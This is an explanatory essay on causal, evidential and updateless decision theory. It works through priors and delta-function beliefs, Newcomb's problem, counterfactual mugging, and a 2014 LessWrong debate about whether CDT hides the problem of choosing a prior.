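# Causal decision theory, the delta-function prior and the problem of choosing a prior

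## Newcomb's problem, priors and posteriors, and choosing acts or policies

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent that follows it chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given what the agent believes when deciding. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent who faces a very good predictor. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares (2014) calls CDT the academic standard but argues that it is broken.

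Soares published that post on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and decisions, and a long argument followed in the comments. One commenter wrote that CDT hides the difficulty of choosing starting beliefs by "setting its priors to a delta function". Another replied that a CDT agent needs only its current beliefs and called this a real advantage. They were arguing over a game that pays $1,000 to any agent that would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They disagreed about how an agent's beliefs before it sees its situation relate to its beliefs afterwards.

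### Priors, posteriors and delta functions

Bayesians measure strength of belief with numbers from 0 to 1, which they call credences. If a list of possibilities covers every case without overlap, an agent's credences in them must add up to 1. A prior is the set of credences an agent holds before taking some evidence into account. When the evidence arrives, the agent conditions on it to get the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as setting the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplying the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Priors and posteriors are relative to a piece of evidence, so the posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next.

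Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. The posterior credence in a hypothesis H, given evidence E, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. An agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, tosses the coin once and sees heads. The numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the 60% coin and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the 40% coin. The total probability of heads was therefore 0.50, and the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4. A second agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in the 40% coin. For this agent, the same toss gives numerators of 0.06 for the 60% coin and 0.36 for the 40% coin, so the posterior for the 40% coin is still about 0.86. Both agents applied the same rule to the same evidence, and they disagree because they started with different priors.

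A delta function here is a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one possibility. The name comes from the physicist Paul Dirac, who used an infinitely narrow spike to represent a mass or charge at a single point. An agent whose prior is a delta function on the 40% coin computes 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 1 after seeing heads, and it would get the same answer after a hundred heads in a row. No evidence that the agent thinks possible can change its belief. If something happens that the agent gave probability zero, the rule requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. An agent can also arrive at a delta function undogmatically, by starting with a spread-out prior and getting evidence that eliminates every possibility but one.

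Coherence, the requirement that credences fit together as probabilities, does not determine which prior an agent should start with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. After seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black, an agent with one coherent prior becomes more confident that the next raven will be black, while an agent with another becomes less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule against bias, usually some version of spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility. But an even spread depends on how one describes the possibilities. If all we know about a square is that its side measures between 1 and 4 centimetres, an even spread over lengths gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres. An even spread over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives the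 same proposition a probability of 3/15, or 1/5. Objective Bayesians have replies, but they have not agreed on a general method for picking the prior.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

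| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To apply CDT, write c for the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of the box, so the same c goes into the calculation for both acts (taking dollars as the measure of utility):

- One box: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $0 = $1,000,000 × c
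- Both boxes: c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × c + $1,000

The expected value of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of c. An optimist with c = 0.99 compares $991,000 with $990,000, and a pessimist with c = 0.01 compares $11,000 with $10,000. The difference is the same at c = 0 and c = 1, where the agent's beliefs about the box are a delta function. So in this problem a CDT agent can choose without settling what c is. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, add that c should be low for such an agent, since anyone able to follow the argument, including the predictor, can see that it ends in two-boxing.

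The philosopher David Lewis gave a general form of this calculation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes alongside several rivals. The agent lists the hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its present acts, and gives each one a credence. To evaluate an act, it works out how good the act would be if each hypothesis were true, then averages the results, weighted by credence. In Newcomb's problem, the only hypotheses needed are that the box is full and that it is empty.

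Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the main alternative. An EDT agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. In practice it conditions on the act as it would on any other piece of news. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an agent that learns that it has one-boxed, the probability of a full box is 0.99. For one that learns that it has two-boxed, the probability is 0.01. The sums are now

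- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and the EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. The predictor need not be anything like this good. If it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%.

An exception arises when the agent's prior over its own acts is a delta function, which puts all the probability on one act. An agent can condition on an act only if it gives that act nonzero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent that is already certain it will two-box. It cannot condition on one-boxing, so two-boxing is the only act it can evaluate, and it two-boxes. If it were certain it would one-box, it would one-box for the same reason. A sufficiently extreme prior can therefore make an EDT agent choose any act, whatever it knows about the world.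 CDT does not have this weakness, because its calculation never uses the probability of the agent's own act.

Which calculation is right remains in dispute. One-boxers point out that they leave with the million, while two-boxers typically leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed and a one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,000 more. They also object to EDT with a case in which a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard version of EDT, the agent gives up smoking because lighting a cigarette would be evidence of the lesion, even though giving it up does not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this objection to EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Their predictor responds only to the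 choice it foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so any agent can get the million by being predictably a one-boxer.

### From acts to policies

CDT and EDT agents both observe their situation and then look for the best act. An agent can instead evaluate policies, which are rules that assign an act to each situation the agent might observe, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is blue". Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes this approach. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, as estimated by its prior beliefs. The agent then does what that policy prescribes for the situation it observes.

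The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai pictures the world as one of many possible programs, some of which run the agent's decision procedure. The agent assigns each program a fixed probability. When it receives an input, it chooses the output that would give the best results on average across the programs, weighted by those probabilities. It can ignore programs that never give it that input and don't otherwise depend on its output, because its choice makes no difference to them. But it does not condition on the input, so it does not set these programs' probabilities to zero and rescale the others.

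Dai's example is called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. If the predictor makes no mistakes, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Paying is therefore a much better policy according to the prior, and a UDT agent that sees heads hands over the money. An agent that conditions on heads ignores the tails case, so it compares $0 with $100 and refuses.

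This answer depends on the prior. If the coin lands heads with probability p instead of one half, the average for paying becomes (1 − p) × $10,100, which exceeds $100 only when p is below about 0.99. A UDT agent that sees the coin has landed heads therefore still needs the prior probability of heads to decide whether to pay, while an agent that has conditioned on heads no longer needs it.

According to Arbital's article *Updateless decision theories*, updating first and choosing a policy without updating lead to the same behaviour in normal problems but can lead to different behaviour in some problems like Newcomb's. A policy's expected utility under the prior is a sum with one term for each possible observation. If the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the agent can maximise each term separately, and it will pick the act that an agent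 with the corresponding posterior would pick. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent scored on how well it predicts each draw does best with the policy of always stating the fraction of red among the remaining balls. A Bayesian who conditioned after every draw would make the same predictions, but the UDT agent reaches them without conditioning. In counterfactual mugging the terms can't be maximised separately, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads.

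The 2009 version had the agent choose the best output for the one input it had received, rather than a whole policy. Dai fixed this flaw in a February 2010 post. LessWrong's entry gives an example of the problem. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. If it considers only the result it sees, it may expect that it would have asked for $10 after the other result, and so ask for $10 now. If it instead compares all four possible policies, it finds that asking for $20 in both cases is best, so it asks for $20. "UDT" below means the repaired version.

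A UDT agent therefore evaluates a policy before updating, whereas a CDT agent evaluates an act after updating. The two also interpret "if" differently when they ask what would happen if they did something. A CDT agent's "if" is causal. The agent imagines changing the act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the opaque box. An EDT agent's "if" is evidential, since the agent treats the act as ordinary evidence. Dai's UDT agent considers the logical consequences of its decision procedure giving one output rather than another, so an exact copy of the procedure, or an accurate prediction of it, changes too. LessWrong's entry places this "if" closer to the evidential one than to the causal one.

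An agent's answer to the question of timing does not determine its answer about "if". For example, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, as a UDT agent does. But in counterfactual mugging, once it has seen the coin land heads, it keeps its $100, as a CDT agent does, provided it is sure that it is not a simulation run by the predictor.

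## The 2014 exchange and the two games behind it

Soares published *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* in September 2014, and the argument about priors grew out of its game with coloured tokens. Two players sit in separate rooms. Each has a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to give it away. If both give, each gets $200, and if both keep, each gets $100. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $300. Keeping is worth $100 more whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent keeps. Soares then has the agent play against an exact copy of itself. Now the only possible results are $200 each and $100 each, but the CDT agent still keeps its token because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

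The first of the two commenters posted as dankane, and *All of dankane's Comments + Replies* collects those comments and many of the replies. dankane agreed that CDT does badly against a copy but denied that this counts against CDT in particular, because any decision theory can fail if the world can respond to the program an agent runs. For example, a universe could charge $100 to everyone who runs program X. dankane also described two games. In REWARD, the agent may take $1,000 or leave it. In PUNISHMENT, it loses $1,000,000 if it is the kind of agent that takes the money in REWARD. A program that does well in one game does badly in the other. Soares conceded that no decision theory beats all its rivals everywhere, but he objected to where a CDT agent ends up when it revises its own decision procedure.

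Another commenter, one_forward, asked for a case in which an agent that fully and correctly understands its situation would do better with CDT than with UDT. dankane suggested a universe in which every CDT agent receives $1,000. one_forward accepted the example but narrowed the question to universes that can predict what an agent will choose but can't tell which algorithm produces the choice. That ability is enough to set up Newcomb's problem. one_forward argued that a UDT agent in such a universe can always make the same choices as a CDT agent, and will depart from them only when that leads to a better result.

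The next offer from dankane followed the new rule: "Have $1000 if you would have two-boxed in Newcomb's problem." This is the anti-Newcomb game. It pays any agent that would take both boxes, whatever its algorithm, so CDT agents get the money.

The second commenter, nshepperd, replied that the best policy depends on how likely this offer is compared with Newcomb's problem. dankane called this one of the annoying things about UDT. A UDT agent can't choose its strategy from its posterior alone. It needs a prior, and dankane had no idea how anyone would determine a prior over Newcomb's problem and the anti-Newcomb game. dankane added that, in any case, UDT does lose this game if one of the two is more common.

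nshepperd answered that nobody had said winning was easy, and that the difficulty isn't specific to UDT. On this view CDT merely hides the problem, by "setting its priors to a delta function" when the time comes to choose. A CDT agent could win by rewriting itself beforehand if it knew how often each game occurs, but it might never get the chance.

dankane rejected the description. CDT doesn't set its priors to anything, the rejoinder ran, because it is a theory on which the agent's action depends only on its posterior. Such an agent can respond to what the world is actually like and ignore every possibility it has ruled out. dankane thought this mattered a great deal in practice, because the prior that people on the forum usually had in mind is the Kolmogorov prior, which favours worlds that short computer programs can generate, and it is close to impossible to work out what that prior implies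 about anything. As for the lack of a chance to self-modify, it does harm only when the agent's original code affects the rest of the world. If Newcomb's problem begins in the middle, with the agent already standing in front of the boxes, the UDT agent finds the opaque box full and the CDT agent finds it empty. The scenario favours UDT before either of them has done anything.

Meanwhile, one_forward disputed the claim that UDT loses. If a UDT agent knows that the anti-Newcomb game is much more likely, it will two-box in Newcomb's problem and do just as well as CDT. If Newcomb's problem is more common, it will one-box and do better. dankane replied that it makes no sense to ask what UDT does in a situation without naming the prior. nshepperd suggested that one could assume the agent was certain from the start of meeting the game in question, but that this is an unrealistic model of the world.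 By then dankane also worried that both games are so improbable on any reasonable prior that there seems to be no meaningful way to estimate the ratio of their probabilities.

### What the two games pay

Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets Newcomb's problem, and q the prior probability that it meets the anti-Newcomb game. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the payoffs are as follows.

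| | Newcomb's problem | Anti-Newcomb game | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | 1,000,000p |
| Policy of two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000p + 1,000q |

One-boxing is the better policy when 1,000,000p exceeds 1,000p + 1,000q, which simplifies to q < 999p. If the agent is sure to meet exactly one of the games, two-boxing gets $1,000 either way. One-boxing averages $500,000 at even odds, and its average falls to $1,000 only when the chance of Newcomb's problem is one in a thousand.

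dankane and one_forward were both right, about different things. A UDT agent whose prior puts q below 999p will one-box, and if it then meets the anti-Newcomb game, it gets nothing while a CDT agent gets $1,000. But its average over both games, weighted by its own prior, can't be lower than a CDT agent's, because two-boxing is one of the policies it compares. If the prior is wrong, its actual average can be lower. For example, an agent that thinks the two games are equally common will one-box. If the anti-Newcomb game is in fact 5,000 times as common, that agent averages about $200 per game, while a CDT agent gets $1,000 every time.

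How accurately the agent must know the ratio of the two games' probabilities depends on the size of the anti-Newcomb prize. If the prize is $1,000, an agent can misjudge the ratio by a factor of several hundred and still choose correctly, provided that the true ratio is somewhere near even odds. If the prize is $1,000,000, two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,000,000q, and one-boxing is better only when q < 0.999p. The agent then has to know which game is more common, and near even odds a very small error gives it the wrong policy. The complaint that nobody knows how to set this prior is therefore much more serious for a $1,000,000 prize than for the $1,000 prize dankane actually offered.

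A fallible predictor hardly changes the first threshold. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that both games use its predictions. One-boxing is then the better policy when q/p is below 1,000 − 1/(2a − 1). An accuracy of 99% gives a threshold of about 998.98, and even 60% gives 995. The threshold reaches zero at an accuracy of 50.05%, where one-boxing loses its advantage in Newcomb's problem.

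The anti-Newcomb game is unusual because the agent makes no choice in it. Someone predicts what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and decides on that basis whether to pay. The game rewards a disposition that the agent can exercise only in Newcomb's problem. A comment on *Newcomb II*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar game that does include a choice. The agent gets $1,000 if it two-boxes in both Newcomb's problem and the new game, and otherwise nothing. The threshold is again 999p, because an agent that would one-box in Newcomb's problem gets nothing whatever it does in the new game, and one that would two-box can collect the $1,000 by two-boxing again.

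Wolfgang Schwarz, himself a two-boxer, gives a reason in *Poor one-boxers* (2012) not to count the $1,000 in CDT's favour. He imagines a pensioner who cares only about the money they can spend today. Each morning the pensioner receives an ordinary payment and then faces a small Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the transparent box, $100 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor who is 99% accurate. The ordinary payment is $1,000 if the pensioner took both boxes the day before, and $100 otherwise. When the pensioner chooses, they already have today's payment and don't care about tomorrow's, so EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as usual. On most days the EDT pensioner has $200 to spend and the CDT pensioner has $1,010.

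Lewis had conjectured that nobody could build a reversed Newcomb's problem in which the two-boxers end up rich, and Schwarz thinks this story at least comes close. But the CDT pensioner did not choose two boxes to get the $1,000. The payment rule happens to favour two-boxers, and it could as easily have favoured one-boxers. Schwarz concludes that it would be unfair to mock the one-boxers for being poor here, or the two-boxers in the ordinary version. The same holds for the anti-Newcomb game, where a CDT agent's winnings come from a choice it would have made for unrelated reasons.

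Those winnings don't come from its handling of the prior either. If an agent sees that it is in Newcomb's problem and conditions on that, the probability of the anti-Newcomb game drops to zero, which removes the only term in the table above that favoured two-boxing. If the agent then compared policies using this updated belief, it would one-box with more confidence than before. The CDT agent two-boxes because it holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, and it would do so for any p and q. The pair of games shows that a policy can depend on a ratio of probabilities, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, which the delta-function remark is about.

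### When the probabilities of situations cancel

Most decisions don't raise this difficulty. A doctor with a feverish patient doesn't ask how likely it was that the next patient would have a fever. To see why, write P(1), P(2) and so on for the prior probabilities of the situations an agent might face, and u(1, a) for the average payoff of doing a in situation 1. Suppose again that the payoff in each situation depends only on what the agent does there. A policy that prescribes act a₁ in situation 1, a₂ in situation 2 and so on then has the expected utility

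P(1) × u(1, a₁) + P(2) × u(2, a₂) + …

If the agent replaces a₁ with another act b₁, only the first term changes, and the total changes by

P(1) × [u(1, b₁) − u(1, a₁)].

As long as P(1) is above zero, it affects the size of this change but not whether the change is a gain or a loss. The agent can therefore find the best policy one situation at a time, without knowing how probable any of the situations was. If one drug cures 80% of feverish patients and another cures 60%, the first is the better choice for them whether they make up a tenth of the practice or nine tenths. (The cure rates are another matter. They are averages over the diseases a feverish patient might have, so they still depend on the doctor's posterior, and through it on a prior over diseases.)

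Statisticians know this result as the equivalence of two ways of analysing a decision. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a reprint of a 1960s book, begins with these "two basic modes of analysis". In the extensive form, the statistician takes the data, computes the posterior and finds the best act. In the normal form, the statistician compares complete decision rules before seeing any data. A set of notes on *Bayesian decision theory* proves the equivalence in a few lines and traces it to Abraham Wald and David Blackwell, among others. A rule's average loss is its expected loss under the posterior, averaged over all the data that might turn up, so a rule that minimises the expected posterior loss for each set of data also minimises the average.

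Economists use the equivalence to justify Bayesian updating itself. They call an agent dynamically consistent if, after it learns something, it still wants to carry out the plan it would have made for that case in advance. According to the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating. An agent should act on its posterior because that is how it carries out the plan that was best by its prior. Where the condition on payoffs fails, anyone who defends acting on the posterior, as dankane did, needs another argument.

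The equivalence also relies on the agent having a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents that have a set of probability distributions and choose the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Their set-up meets the condition on payoffs because the loss depends only on the act and an unknown fact, such as a doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's disease. The best rule before the observation and the best act after it always agree when the agent has one distribution, but they can differ when it has a set of them.

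An agent that uses a range of priors instead of choosing one, and guards against the worst case, can make a plan and then reject it after updating, even when nobody is predicting what it will do. Suppose a fair coin decides a first toss, and the second toss either always matches the first or always differs from it, but the agent doesn't know which. A bet pays $3 if the second toss is heads and costs $2 if it is tails. Before the first toss, a plan to bet whatever happens is worth 50 cents on average under either hypothesis, so the agent adopts it. Once the agent has seen the first toss, the second is certain to be heads on one hypothesis and tails on the other, so the worst case is a sure loss of $2 and the agent refuses to bet. Grünwald and Halpern prove that planning and updating agree again if the set of distributions meets a condition they call rectangularity and gives every possible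 observation a nonzero probability.

In the 2014 games, what fails is the condition on payoffs. Let the payoff in situation 2 depend on what the agent would do in situation 1. The act a₁ now appears in two terms of the sum, and replacing it with b₁ changes both. If the replacement brings a gain in situation 1 and a loss in situation 2, it improves the policy only when

P(2) / P(1) < gain in situation 1 / loss in situation 2.

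Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000 in the anti-Newcomb game, so the ratio is again 999. Taking the money gains $1,000 in REWARD and loses $1,000,000 in PUNISHMENT, so an agent should take it only if PUNISHMENT is less than a thousandth as likely as REWARD.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities appears in the formula, so it doesn't matter that both may be tiny. An agent that assigns a probability of one in a trillion to each of the 2014 games still has enough reason to one-box. This answers half of the worry that dankane raised at the end of the exchange, but not the other half, that we have no good way to estimate the ratio.

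A CDT agent can miss the best policy even when the condition on payoffs holds and no prior over situations is needed. If q is zero, Newcomb's problem is the only game. The agent's payoff there depends only on what it does there, so p cancels and no one needs to know how common the problem is. The best policy is to one-box, but a CDT agent two-boxes. The textbook equivalence doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent's decision rule doesn't affect the probabilities of facts the agent can't see. In Newcomb's problem, whether the opaque box is full depends on the rule.

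### Counterfactual mugging

A game in which conditioning makes the difference by itself had been on LessWrong for five years. Dai's coin-toss example comes from Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Nesov has the coin the other way round: the predictor, Omega, asks for the $100 after tails and rewards a willing payer with $10,000 after heads. Nesov counts gains and losses rather than final holdings, so refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth

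0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Paying remains the better policy as long as the side that brings the reward has a probability above 1/101, or just under 1%. The ratio formula gives this threshold because the policy loses $100 on one side and gains $10,000 on the other.

An agent that conditions on the coin having landed on the losing side gives the rewarding side probability zero, so it refuses to pay. The refusal doesn't depend on the causal reading of "if", since EDT refuses too, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. The agent's posterior over the coin really is a delta function here, and it reverses the decision.

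A CDT agent that had known about the game before the toss could have committed itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega the $100. But in the story the agent learns of the game and the result at the same moment, so it has no time to sign anything. Nesov also rules out two other ways to justify paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't pay now in the hope of a better deal next time. (LessWrong Wiki's entry suggests that a CDT agent would probably pay if the game were repeated.) And the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them, and the agent can't count on a counterpart in another world collecting the money.

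This last stipulation makes the probability of one half in the calculation look strange. Another LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asks where that number comes from. Omega said the coin was fair, but if the coin was always going to land on tails, the one half describes only what the agent didn't know before it heard the result. A UDT agent keeps using the number after it hears the result.

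Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* argued at length over whether that is reasonable. One argument for paying starts with the case where the coin lands the other way. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but that it simulated your response to a request for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss both cases are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. The reply was that the two cases are no longer equally likely. The coin has landed, the game won't happen again, and handing over $100 now doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Both sides accept the calculation that gives $4,950, but they disagree about whether an agent should still act on it after the coin has landed.

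Another commenter tried to make the case more ordinary. A company sells $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and comes to your door when only two tickets are left and one of them must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses. Do you owe Bob $100? Some respondents thought you plainly do, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and want him to do the same again, and neither reason applies to Omega. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket if he had thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing one. If he wouldn't have, then whether you get the prize doesn't depend on whether you would repay him.

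A symmetric version of the game removes the gamble. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An agent that conditions on the result reasons each time that its $100 can't affect the reward, so it refuses and gets nothing. Always paying beats never paying whatever probability the agent gives to heads, so the loss comes entirely from ignoring the result that didn't occur, not from a poor choice of prior.

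In economists' terms, the game creates a conflict between dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which in this literature means that an agent's preferences ignore what would have happened in cases it has since ruled out. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) describes the two as compatible for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. That holds in the standard setting, where nobody pays an agent for what it would have done in other cases. In counterfactual mugging, an agent has to give one of them up. A UDT agent stays dynamically consistent by keeping to its plan, which means letting a ruled-out case influence its choice, while a CDT agent ignores that case and abandons the plan.

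The comments under Nesov's post also describe a counterpart of the anti-Newcomb game, in which a second predictor, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request and offers no choice. One reply asked whether No-mega predicts what the agent would do if it knew about No-mega or what it would do if it had never heard of No-mega. An agent that adjusts its policy to take No-mega into account can collect only in the first case. The offer that dankane made in 2014 is ambiguous in the same way, since it doesn't specify what the agent believes when it two-boxes in the imagined Newcomb's problem.

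To compare the two predictors, the commenter who invented No-mega imagined a box with a number n written on it. No-mega comes out with probability n, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − n) and refusing is worth 10,000n, so a policy of paying is better when n is below 99/299, or about 0.33. (The calculation in the thread arrives at 9/29, about 0.31, because it enters the $100 as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

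The exchange that followed closely resembles the one between dankane and nshepperd. One commenter said that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared, because the chance that Omega exists is then about 1. Another objected that this is updating, which a UDT agent isn't supposed to do, and then asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of a current posterior. The answer was that you should act as your past self would have committed you to act. The objector then saw that the objection had wrongly assumed that your response to Omega matters only in the worlds where Omega appears.

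## What "setting the prior to a delta function" means

nshepperd never spelled out what CDT's delta function leaves out. It might leave out every game except the one the agent is playing, so that an agent standing in front of Newcomb's boxes gives no weight to the anti-Newcomb game. It might leave out every state of the world but one, so that the agent has no uncertainty left at all. Or the certainty might come from whoever wrote the thought experiment and described only one game. A CDT agent does rule out the other games, but so does an EDT agent, and none of these kinds of certainty explains why a CDT agent takes both boxes.

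### Ruling out the other games

Suppose a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to face Newcomb's problem or the anti-Newcomb game. It then finds two boxes, which can happen only in Newcomb's problem. Its posterior over games is now a delta function on Newcomb's problem, and it uses that posterior to compare its acts. Its prior gave the two games equal probability, so dankane had a point in objecting that CDT doesn't set its priors to anything. But the agent now behaves as if its prior had given Newcomb's problem probability 1, which may be all that nshepperd meant.

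An EDT agent goes through the same step. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two theories as formulas that differ in one place. An agent that has observed o picks the act d with the highest value of

- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

E is an expected value, U is the agent's utility, D is its decision, Obs is what it has observed, and the bar means "given". The "do" means that a CDT agent imagines setting its decision to d from outside, whereas an EDT agent imagines learning that its decision is d. Both agents condition on o, so if they start with the same prior, they rule out the same games, and the objection that CDT ignores the anti-Newcomb game also applies to EDT.

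### What the agent still doesn't know

A CDT agent that is sure it is in Newcomb's problem still doesn't know whether the opaque box is full. Lewis allows for this uncertainty by averaging over causal hypotheses, which would be unnecessary if the agent were certain of one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes Lewis's insistence that the weights in this average be "unconditional credences", which stay the same whichever act the agent is considering.

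The agent's credence may still change while it deliberates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can you control the past?* that it is ambiguous whether a CDT agent should update on the fact that it is about to take both boxes and then redo the calculation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this update would bring the credence that the box is full to about 0.01. The credence would reach zero only if the predictor never made mistakes.

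This credence has no effect on the choice in Newcomb's problem, but it can affect other choices. Suppose that, after the predictor has left, a bystander offers the agent $50,000 for whatever is in the opaque box. A CDT agent accepts if its credence that the box is full is below 0.05, and otherwise refuses. If it had a delta function over the contents, it would value them at either nothing or $1,000,000. Another kind of doubt can change the choice between one box and two. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, a CDT agent might take one box if it suspects that it is a simulation run by the predictor.

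Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a theory whose ideal agent does have this kind of complete certainty. "Personal decision theory" tells agents to maximise their own payoff instead of the average payoff in a population of agents. An agent with a correct model of its own case puts all its probability on the true payoff of each act. It also takes both boxes, because it knows that the second box will add $1,000 to whatever the opaque one contains. So a CDT agent, which isn't certain what the opaque box contains, would make the same choice if it were.

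### Certainty by stipulation

Newcomb's problem begins with the boxes already in place. The description doesn't include the probability that the agent would face this game, and readers treat the game as the only one there is. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski observes that people who apply UDT to a problem generally assume the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the description.

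Demski adds that this can require some interpretation. The description of Newcomb's problem can serve as a prior as it stands. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent hears that the coin has landed on the losing side. If the writer put that into the prior with probability 1, a UDT agent would refuse to pay, because the side that brings the reward would have probability 0. To get the usual answer, the writer has to give the agent a prior with even odds on the coin and treat the result as something the agent observes later.

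The same convention applies to other theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an EDT agent, a CDT agent and an agent that follows their own theory, and give each an accurate model of the game. They remark that we would learn little about an agent's skill at making decisions if it thought it was playing checkers when it was playing chess. Neal makes a similar assumption part of Newcomb's problem itself, in which the participants have such strong evidence about the setup that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken.

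nshepperd used this convention in UDT's defence, while admitting that it was unrealistic. If a UDT agent starts out certain that it will face the anti-Newcomb game, a policy of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem costs it nothing and wins it the $1,000.

Such certainty can be far from the truth, as an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) shows. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, and that 92% of those who took only the closed box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The other box held 20 points. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took only the closed box. Neal guesses that the experimenters always put the 250 points in the closed box. If so, everyone who took only that box gave up 20 points without gaining anything.

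Neal's own plan for a real Newcomb's problem would also require deception. The predictor would sort people by traits such as height and education, and would need data on how often each group takes one box. To collect the data, it would first run trial rounds on people who wrongly believed the predictor already worked. An agent that knew of this plan would have a reason to assign some probability to being in a trial round.

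### A different delta function for each game

An agent that conditions on its evidence becomes certain that it is playing Newcomb's problem in one case and the anti-Newcomb game in the other. Posteriors are supposed to change with the evidence, but no single prior can give probability 1 to both games, because they exclude one another.

This leads to conflicting policies for Newcomb's problem if an agent chooses policies and someone gives it a new prior for each game. The agent will choose to one-box in Newcomb's problem if its prior is concentrated on that problem, but to two-box in it if its prior is concentrated on the anti-Newcomb game.

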